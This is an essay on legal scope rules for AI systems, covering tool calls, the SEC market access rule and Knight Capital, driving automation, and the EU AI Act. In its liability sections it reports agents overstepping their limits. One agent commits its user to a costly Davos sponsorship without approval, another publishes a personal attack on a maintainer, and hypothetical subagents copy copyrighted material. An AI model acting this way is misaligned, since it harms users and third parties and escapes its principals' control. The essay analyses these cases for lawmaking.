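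A rule based only on pathways would put this chatbot in the class with the lightest duties. A defender of pathway rules can reply that the case needs a separate capability rule, which would apply when tests show that a model gives substantial help with mass killing, regardless of how its answers reach the world. Such help would be dangerous in nearly any setting, and the developer can test for it and add safeguards before anyone sees an answer. The tests would need to measure how much the model adds to what a reader could already find in books and online, or the rule would cover every model that had learned ordinary science.

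An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and other people can refuse to help, which is a good reason to put duties on suppliers as well. But expert advice could make up for missing skill and help an attacker avoid the suppliers most likely to ask questions. A legislature would therefore do better to cover any system that acts without a person's approval, as well as any model with these few dangerous capabilities, even if it only ever gives advice.

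The capability rule would still depend on how hard the testers try, and it would have to apply before release for open-weight models. If the rule were a licence, it would raise the First Amendment question that Vagle discusses.

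## When the system acts itself: tool calls and direct actuation

The case for lighter rules depends on a person who can refuse bad advice. When a system sends a payment or opens a circuit breaker itself, there may be no such person, so a legislature has to find another point where somebody can stop a mistake. With tool calls there are several such points, because the model's output always passes through other software before it has an effect.

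### How a tool call works

Suppose the wholesaler's payment agent receives an email with an invoice for €4,200.

1. The wholesaler's software sends the model the email and a description of the tools it can use. For the payment tool, the description lists the fields to fill in: payee, account number and amount.
2. The model writes a request that names the payment tool and fills in the fields. No money has moved yet, because the request is only text in a fixed format.
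3. The software reads the request, confirms that the amount is under €5,000, adds the credential that the bank accepts, and sends the order.
4. The bank runs its own checks, makes the payment and returns a confirmation.
5. The software passes the confirmation to the model, which may mark the invoice as paid or start on the next one.

If the invoice is forged, every step can work as intended and the wholesaler still loses €4,200.

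According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own, and the customer's software usually carries out its requests. But Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a model may use these several times before the customer sees a result. For these tools, the model's developer also controls the software that carries out the requests.

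Developers also offer tools that let a model operate a web browser or a whole desktop. If the wholesaler's agent had one, it could log in to the bank's website and pay by clicking buttons. The software would receive only a click at some screen position, so the €5,000 check, written for the payment tool, would never run.

A law could therefore place its requirements at different points, each with its own gap.

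| Point | Who controls it | What a law could require | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The service that issues it and the customer who hands it over | A separate login for each agent, with a spending cap and an expiry date | The agent pays the wrong person an amount under the cap |
| Software that runs the request | Usually the deployer, sometimes the developer | Checks on payee and amount, and approval for large payments | The agent reaches the service another way, such as through a browser |
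| Service that receives the request | Banks, brokers, online shops | Refusal of orders that are too large or look like errors | The service doesn't know what its customer wanted |
| Log | Whoever runs the software | A record of each request, approval and result | The record helps investigators only after the harm |

Credentials are the least settled of these. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires the servers that issue credentials to use OAuth 2.1, which lets a program act on somebody's account without being given the password. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), let each service decide whether to use the authorisation system at all. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, adds that one connection can involve a user and several programs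 and services belonging to different organisations. A bank may then know which program is making a request but have little idea who told it to pay.

### The market access rule

American securities regulators chose which point in the path of an automated order to regulate in 2010. Only brokers and other members can trade directly on a stock exchange, and each broker's orders carry its identifier. By 2010, many brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders electronically under the broker's identifier. Some of these arrangements let orders bypass the broker's own systems, and in the extreme form, which traders called "naked" access, nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

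The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains why the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, thought this dangerous. A trading program could place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and kept sending orders for 300 shares at $20 each, and nobody noticed for two minutes, the total would be:

1,000 × 120 seconds × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

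The SEC was also worried by the events of 6 May 2010, when the market fell more than 5% within minutes and then recovered.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 covers any broker that has direct access to an exchange or gives it to others. The broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. Only authorised people may use the systems, and the broker's surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance that the customer has its own. It must also review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

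In the table's terms, the rule attaches to the credential and to the last software before the exchange. It applies equally whether a person types an order or a program generates it. Nobody has to register the program, test it or explain how it works.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it was updating its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

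The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded for each order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and never retested the function. The 2012 update, which was meant to replace Power Peg, reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the update to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

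When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server turned on Power Peg, which kept trading because it had no working counter. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell, and lost more than $460 million.

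Staff had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. Then the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned Power Peg on there too.

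The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, or roughly $148 million per minute over 45 minutes. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second, too quickly for a person watching a screen to react.

SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, in the first case the agency had brought under the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

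The rule had identified the right place for a check. A control there that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown the fault almost at once, and so would a capital limit that stopped orders automatically. But Knight had installed neither, even though the rule was already in force. Knight's compliance staff had assessed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they were sufficient. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked, without asking what would happen if the router itself failed. The chief executive then signed a certificate that referred to "processes" for compliance, and nobody noticed the wording error.

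Self-assessment is still a weak point. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says in its guide *Market Access Rule* that its examiners have found firms that set limits too high for their kind of business, leave some order types out of their checks, or rely on a vendor's tool without understanding how it works.

Other harms get through even when a broker's checks work well. If a program puts a customer's savings into one bad company, through orders of ordinary size at ordinary prices, nothing looks like an error. The same is true if thousands of programs, each within its own limit, sell the same share on the same afternoon. The rule is good at catching orders that are too big or too many, but it was never meant to screen out unwise trades.

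### Why the rule has lasted

In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), an American broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. An agent can study a customer's investments, decide what to buy and place the order. Whichever broker sends that order to an exchange must check it first, under a rule the SEC wrote with high-speed trading algorithms in mind. Those algorithms have little in common with a language model that reads the news, but the SEC did not have to amend the rule to cover agents' orders.

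The rule has lasted partly because it covers access to the market, not the trading technology, and sets no dollar figure that inflation or faster computers could make obsolete. Each broker sets its own limits and has to review them. A compute threshold, by contrast, is tied to the technology and uses a fixed number that faster computers can make obsolete. Another reason, specific to stock markets, is that exchanges already accepted orders only through identified, licensed firms, so a trader who disliked the checks had no other way to reach the market.

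That last condition limits how far other lawmakers can copy the idea. Banks and card networks are in much the same position as brokers, so a similar rule could work for payments by AI agents. But an agent that posts on a website, sends emails or runs code on a rented server often doesn't go through a licensed firm that could refuse. For those actions, a law would have to create a gatekeeper or put the duty on the deployer.

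Robinhood's safeguards mostly limit what the agent's credential allows. The agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. The customer can disconnect it with one tap, and an agent that makes purchases gets its own virtual card with a spending limit. Customers can choose to approve each purchase. But according to the company's disclosures, the customer is responsible for every order the agent places, and Robinhood does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

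The market access rule doesn't settle whether a broker can do that, because it is meant to protect the market and the broker's finances. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress writing with five colleagues, asked the SEC in June whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. They also asked whether agents trained on similar data might all trade in the same direction and make the market more volatile.

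FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes FINRA's rules as technology neutral and reminds firms that they still apply to generative AI. FINRA's 2027 oversight report goes further for AI agents. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggests that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs, make clear who can shut an agent down, and keep agents out of trading and payment systems altogether. A brokerage that followed this advice would restrict its own agents more than Robinhood restricts its customers' agents.

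### Who is driving

A car's driving software sends commands to the brakes and steering, and nobody can review each one first. Vehicle law has dealt with this by deciding who counts as the driver. Most such laws use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | What the car does | Who has to watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver |
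| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | The driver |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Nobody, but the driver must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in some conditions and stops safely if it can't continue | Nobody |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nobody |

The important boundary in driving automation is between Levels 2 and 3. It depends on whether the manufacturer tells the driver to keep watching, and it is a poor guide to what the car can do. A Level 2 system may handle city streets, junctions and roundabouts, while a Level 3 system works only in slow motorway traffic. A pathway rule would class both as direct actuation, because the driver can brake in an emergency but cannot refuse an action beforehand.

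Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar boundary. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Before a vehicle can be sold as self-driving, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. Self-driving vehicles as a whole must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving, but she is still responsible for things like insurance. If the car asks her to take over and gives her enough time, she becomes the driver again. For bad driving, the Act relies mainly on fines, orders to fix the problem and the loss of authorisation. Interface described the company as criminally liable, but the Act's criminal offences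 deal with false or missing safety information.

Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if an insured self-driving car causes an accident, the insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to prove which line of code was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

American states have had to adjust traffic laws written for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to cite. Since July 2026, California's AB 1777 has allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice of a violation. The state agency that issues permits for driverless cars can take these notices into account. Legislators only had to replace the driver with the manufacturer and could leave the rest of the traffic code as it was.

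### Disputes over supervised driving

The hardest arguments are about Level 2 systems, because the software does most of the driving but the law still treats the person as the driver. Manufacturers point out that the driver has agreed to pay attention and can brake or steer at any moment. Critics reply that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, which fits the evidence on automation bias, and that names such as "Autopilot" encourage drivers to stop watching.

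The US road safety agency, NHTSA, found some evidence supporting the critics. Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen its checks on driver attention. In April 2024 NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot seemed to play a part. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle agency adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its driver-assistance features misleadingly.

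In Florida in 2019, the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. In 2025, a federal jury put two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

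A rule that made the driver fully responsible at Level 2 would have left Tesla owing nothing. The jury could divide the blame because a court judges one accident after the fact, whereas a scope rule must define in advance who is covered. A law that applies only from Level 3 up also gives companies a reason to keep a capable system at Level 2, where the customer is the driver. Lighter duties that apply at Level 2 as well as above it can reduce that incentive. NHTSA has taken this approach since 2021 by requiring companies to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones.

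Responsibility can also fall on the nearest person when no one else is held responsible. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts that prosecutors concluded there was no basis for charging Uber after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The paper warns that the law tends to blame the closest human, whatever that person could control. The test driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

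### Machines run by general models

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers most machines, including industrial robots. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but an outside body has to assess a machine if a machine-learning system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs one of its safety functions, such as detecting a person and stopping a blade. This requirement depends on what the software does inside the machine, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The term "self-evolving" may not cover a network that stopped learning before the machine left the factory.

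These rules are based on the assumption that a machine's manufacturer chose its control software, but a company that buys a robot can now connect it to a general-purpose language model that issues its commands.

A model can move a robot's arm with the same kind of structured request it would use to pay an invoice. Whether the request counts as a tool call or direct actuation depends on what receives it and whether anyone approves it, and the model's developer may not know either.

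The Machinery Regulation partly deals with this through its rules on substantial modification. A company takes on the manufacturer's duties if it changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new danger that calls for new protective measures. A warehouse operator that connected a language model to its robot arms could therefore legally become a manufacturer.

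The warehouse could also borrow from the market access rule and put a separate controller between the model and the motors to block any fast movement when a person is near. It would work the same way whether the model is clumsy or skilful. But it wouldn't block a slow movement that is unsafe for other reasons, so the robot might still put a box of glassware where somebody will trip over it.

### Who pays when an agent does harm

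Preventive checks will miss some harms, and courts then have to decide who pays. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame.

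The law has no threshold, and it can be that broad because it only removes an excuse. For the same reason, it doesn't tell a court how to divide the blame. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a method for doing so, drawing on cases that include one reported by the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

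Yao would have the court use the agent's log to determine whether a person had set the overall goal, whether the agent's steps led from that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within its permissions, and whether it took a high-risk step without asking. Heyneman had set the goal but never approved the sponsorship the agent used to pursue it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client chooses the result and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Liability would then fall mainly on whoever built or supplied the agent without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would share it if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted discretion over spending.

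If the agent had instead pursued an aim that nobody gave it, Yao would release the user from liability entirely and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, without requiring proof of carelessness.

The contractor comparison has a weakness, because a human contractor can be sued and may have insurance, so the victim can still claim from somebody if the client is excused. An AI agent has no money, so the whole loss falls on a company. That seems fair if the company sold a finished agent with payment powers, but it is harder to justify if a developer released an open-weight model and a stranger connected it to a bank account. Yao lists the developer, the tool provider and the deployer as possible defendants without choosing between them in general, so liability would depend largely on who could have added the missing cap.

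Logs would matter a great deal under this method, but victims often don't have them. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had let it blog freely and reportedly had not read the post. The maintainer could see the post but not the instructions behind it. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled the logging, which would give companies a reason to keep good records.

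Mukherjee and Chang are more concerned with laws that require proof of what a defendant intended or foresaw. In their example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates several smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was innocent and general, the developer can point to the tool's many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the system's goals as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight and its safety features as evidence of care, and then trace these back to the people and companies whose choices shaped them.

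They also cite Roman law, under which a master who gave a slave a fund to run a business was liable for the slave's contracts up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the deal himself. A separate trading account for an AI agent limits the customer's losses in a similar way, but a modern court could hold the customer liable for more than the amount in the account if the agent injured somebody else.

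Proof of intent matters most in financial crime, because the main American law against securities fraud requires it. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could replace proof of intent if an agent manipulates a market and no person told it to. A broker that let the agent's orders through unchecked could still face charges under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC enforced against Knight Capital without having to prove that anyone there meant to flood the market.

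## The EU AI Act: use, human involvement and compute in one law

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines several of the scope rules compared so far. It covers some systems because of their intended use, but exempts some of these because they have little effect on the decision a person makes. It also places extra duties on developers of the largest models, based on the compute used to train them.

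Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the Act's name for a company that develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Deployers have fewer duties.

### Regulated products and listed uses

Apart from its bans, the Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Providers must manage these systems' risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and document how the systems work before selling them.

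A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it is such a product itself. The product must also be one that an outside body has to assess before sale. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would normally be a safety component, while software that chooses where an empty lift waits normally would not.

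*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified this category in July 2026. Systems that only improve qualities such as convenience or performance do not count as safety components, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus also took machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which will apply to robot arms in warehouses by August 2028.

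A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The listed uses include ranking job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness, and serving as a safety component in electricity supply. A use that is not listed is not high-risk under this annex, even if it is dangerous.

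In both cases the classification depends on the "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can therefore work out before the first sale whether the Act covers its system. The table shows how these rules apply to systems from earlier examples.

| System | What carries out the last step | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants for a manager | A person | Yes |
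| Credit score that a loan officer reads | A person | Yes |
| Grid model that advises an engineer | A person | Probably |
| Grid model that switches breakers directly | A device | Probably |
| Agent that pays a wholesaler's invoices | Software | No |
| Agent that trades shares for a customer | Software | No |

The grid model is probably a safety component no matter how the operator installs it, because a mistake could send power down a line that a crew is repairing. The two agents act without anyone's approval and can lose a lot of money, but Annex III doesn't list their uses.

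A pathway rule would rank these systems very differently. The Act's ranking makes sense if the main worry is that software will unfairly deprive somebody of a job or a loan, which can happen even when a manager makes the final decision, but it makes less sense if the main worry is damage that happens before anyone can stop it.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the criteria, which include how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. A pathway rule would use these features, but here they only guide the Commission when it revises the list.

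### Systems that only help with a decision

Article 6(3) comes closer to a pathway rule. It exempts a system with a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrates with examples:

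- It does a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by pointing out contradictions in a report.
- It detects departures from earlier decisions, such as unusual marks from a teacher, and does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the laws and internal guidelines an official needs when deciding on a benefits claim.

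The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and it is not binding. Under the draft, a provider can't get the exemption simply by requiring a person to review the output. The exemption depends on the task the software does and how close that task is to the final decision. For example, software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but it would probably stop qualifying if it also labelled documents "useful" or "less useful" for the official. Software that recommends an outcome in a particular case does not qualify.

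The tests in California's privacy rules and the SCHUFA ruling depend on how the lender uses a credit score, but the AI Act classifies the scoring system as high-risk however careful the loan officer is.

The AI Act's test is the easiest of these to apply before a sale, because a provider knows what its software does but may not know how customers will use the results. The drawback is that employing careful reviewers doesn't lower the risk classification of a lender's system. Lenders still can't skip the review, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

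A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as people's performance at work, health, finances or behaviour. Credit scoring is an obvious case. A less obvious one in the draft is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions. It might qualify, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A customs tool that rates the risk of containers doesn't profile people, because it assesses goods.

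Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies. They must document their reasoning, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. A provider gains by describing its product as preparatory, and the Commission says the conditions must be interpreted narrowly.

Nobody has to assess the system's risk separately. Under the draft, a system that meets one of the four conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the Act's approach as an abstract assessment, in which legislators and the Commission define the risk levels in advance and leave part of the assessment of actual risks to providers and deployers. This makes the exemption predictable, but also makes the exact wording of the conditions very important.

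Companies could try to use the exemption by splitting a product into modules that each appear to do something minor. One might sort job applications, another extract the candidates' qualifications, and another compare them with the job description. The European Commission would treat the modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision. It would do the same with AI agents that work together on a high-risk task.

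### How a law about uses gained a compute threshold

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and based it on how people would use AI systems. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), the proposal did not cover general-purpose models, which the Council and the Parliament added. These models fitted the original design badly because the developer of a model that can write poems, rank job applicants and explain tax law has no single intended purpose to declare, and a company that uses the model to rank applicants may know little about how the developer trained it.

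In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a version of the Act with provisions on general-purpose AI. The Parliament's version of June 2023 set duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt to many tasks. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on separate rules for general-purpose models, including the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024.

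This history is good evidence that a list of uses can quickly become incomplete, because the 2021 draft was already missing one of the most important developments in the technology before it became law. The history is weaker evidence for compute thresholds. Negotiators needed some way to separate the most advanced models from the rest, and compute was available and easy to measure. But they kept the list of uses and let the Commission override the compute figure in both directions.

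Gardhouse and colleagues think agents now strain the Act in a similar way. The Act's rules work best when a system's boundaries are clear at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company has a distinct role. But an agent can take on new tasks after deployment, using tools from several companies.

### The presumption of systemic risk

All providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

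Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the standard rises as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

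The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. The provider can submit arguments against the classification at the same time. For example, a start-up that trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2027 could contest the presumption by showing that the model scores far below that year's leading models.

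The start-up must show that its model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If it fails, the Commission must reject its arguments, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Showing that the model trails the leading ones might not be enough, because a mediocre chatbot can still be good at breaking into computers. Rebuttals can exclude models that the threshold wrongly captures, but only one at a time, which becomes slow and expensive if cheaper chips bring hundreds of models above the threshold.

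The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
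- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end-users

The list includes measures from almost every stage between the training run and the public. Autonomy and tools are relevant to the causal pathway, and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* confirms that they can be decisive in a designation. But a designation applies to the model, while the company that builds a product usually chooses the tools. It is unclear whether the Commission should consider only the tools that the model's developer supplies or also those that customers commonly connect.

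Designation could cover the team of 30 that distilled a hacking model for $5 million, which most of the American bills would miss. Somebody would first have to bring the model to the Commission's attention. The model would also have to be general-purpose, meaning it can competently do a wide range of tasks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a frontier model could in principle be too narrow to meet that definition. If the team had trained its model to do little besides break into networks, Article 51 might not apply.

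### When somebody changes the model

Many companies take a general-purpose model and train it further. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that the indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

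Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The cutoff is then 2 × 10²⁵, so another company could add 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations without becoming a provider under this test. That is nearly twice the compute at which the Act presumes systemic risk in a new model.

If the company cannot be expected to know or estimate the original model's compute, it uses a substitute figure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For a model above the compute threshold, the substitute is always lower, and therefore stricter, than a third of the model's actual compute, so companies have a reason to ask the developer for the number.

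The one-third test can give the wrong answer for reinforcement learning. If a different company had given GPT-4o the extra training that produced o1, the compute would have been far below the one-third threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the training arguably changed the model's capabilities significantly, which would meet the general standard.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify models become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and defines these by the one-third figure. A company that crosses that threshold also has duties only for its own modification. The Commission wanted to spare the thousands of companies that make small changes to models, and a high cutoff does that well. The 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos suggested for counting fine-tuning would cover more of these companies.

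The guidelines handle distillation better, which the Act's text does not address. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that when a developer makes a smaller version of a large model, the smaller model's compute count includes the compute used for the original. The smaller version is therefore still a general-purpose model if the original was one.

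Connecting a model to a bank account takes no training compute, so it cannot make anyone the provider of a new model. The Act deals with changes like this at the level of the system. Under Article 25, if a company changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, the company takes on a provider's duties, even if it trained nothing.

### An agent with no declared purpose

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that can read email, browse the web and make payments. The agent runs on another company's model, trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. On its website, the software company promises help with "anything you do at a desk", and neither the website nor the terms of service mention evaluating job applicants, credit scoring or any other use listed in Annex III.

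The model's developer has the duties for systemic risk unless it rebuts the presumption. The seller has none of these duties because it didn't train or modify the model. Its own duties depend on whether the agent counts as an AI system and, if so, whether it is high-risk.

It was somewhat unclear whether every agent is an AI system under the Act. The Act's definition refers to systems that generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and does not mention actions. In November 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave the Commission's first views on agents. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, then asked for clarification and warned that the definition might not cover an agent's autonomous actions.

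The European Commission currently holds that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them. Nannini and colleagues agree, because the definition includes outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", as an agent's request to make a payment does. This seems the better interpretation. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary", but few of the difficulties for the office agent depend on this definition.

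The seller's silence about purposes matters more. Under the draft guidelines, a system that its provider presents as broadly useful, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intended for those uses too. The office agent would therefore be high-risk, particularly because ranking job applicants is an obvious use for it. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't help if the advertising still showed the agent choosing whom to interview.

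Taken literally, this would make nearly every general assistant high-risk by default, including some used only to manage calendars. Compliance would also be hard. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. Sellers will probably respond by excluding the Annex III uses clearly and everywhere, as the draft invites them to do.

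Suppose the seller does this, and a bakery with 12 employees uses the agent to rank applicants anyway. The bakery has changed the agent's purpose, so under Article 25 it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The Omnibus requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known faults and access for testing. But that duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. The bakery would then have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to fulfil them. In practice it would have to stop using the agent to rank applicants, which is presumably what the legislators wanted, but it might never learn about the rule.

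Responsibility is less clear if nobody chooses the high-risk use. The bakery's owner might ask the agent to "get someone in for the Saturday shift", and the agent might search the inbox, rank the nine people who had applied and invite three of them. The seller excluded this use, and the owner never asked for a ranking. Article 25 applies to a company that modifies the intended purpose, and it is doubtful whether a vague request is a modification. A regulator could hold the owner responsible because ranking was a foreseeable way of filling the shift, or the seller because the agent should have refused.

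Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which Claude, while running an office vending machine, proposed to deliver products in person and tried to contact the company's security team when someone pointed out that it was a computer program. The Act requires providers to classify a system before they sell it, which is difficult when the system partly chooses its own tasks.

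Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. In their classification, an agent that processes invoices mainly raises data protection questions, but the same agent becomes high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness. A pathway rule would require a similar inventory. A complete inventory would show that the office agent can make payments without approval, but the Act would not impose high-risk duties for that reason alone.

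The Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to inspect. This addition does not affect which agents are high-risk.

### The dates now in force

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although legislators added them late. The high-risk rules, which were the core of the original proposal, do not apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them because technical standards were late and many governments had not set up the necessary authorities.

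| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until then, the Act imposes no high-risk duties on the provider of a system that ranks job applicants, while the developer of the model inside it may already have to assess systemic risk. Some of the Act's other rules apply to the office agent, including the ban on harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

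Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A credit-scoring program that rarely changes could stay exempt for years. An agent whose seller replaces the underlying model every few months should lose the exemption quickly, but sellers may argue that a new model in the same product isn't a significant design change.

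## Export controls: performance limits and end-use rules

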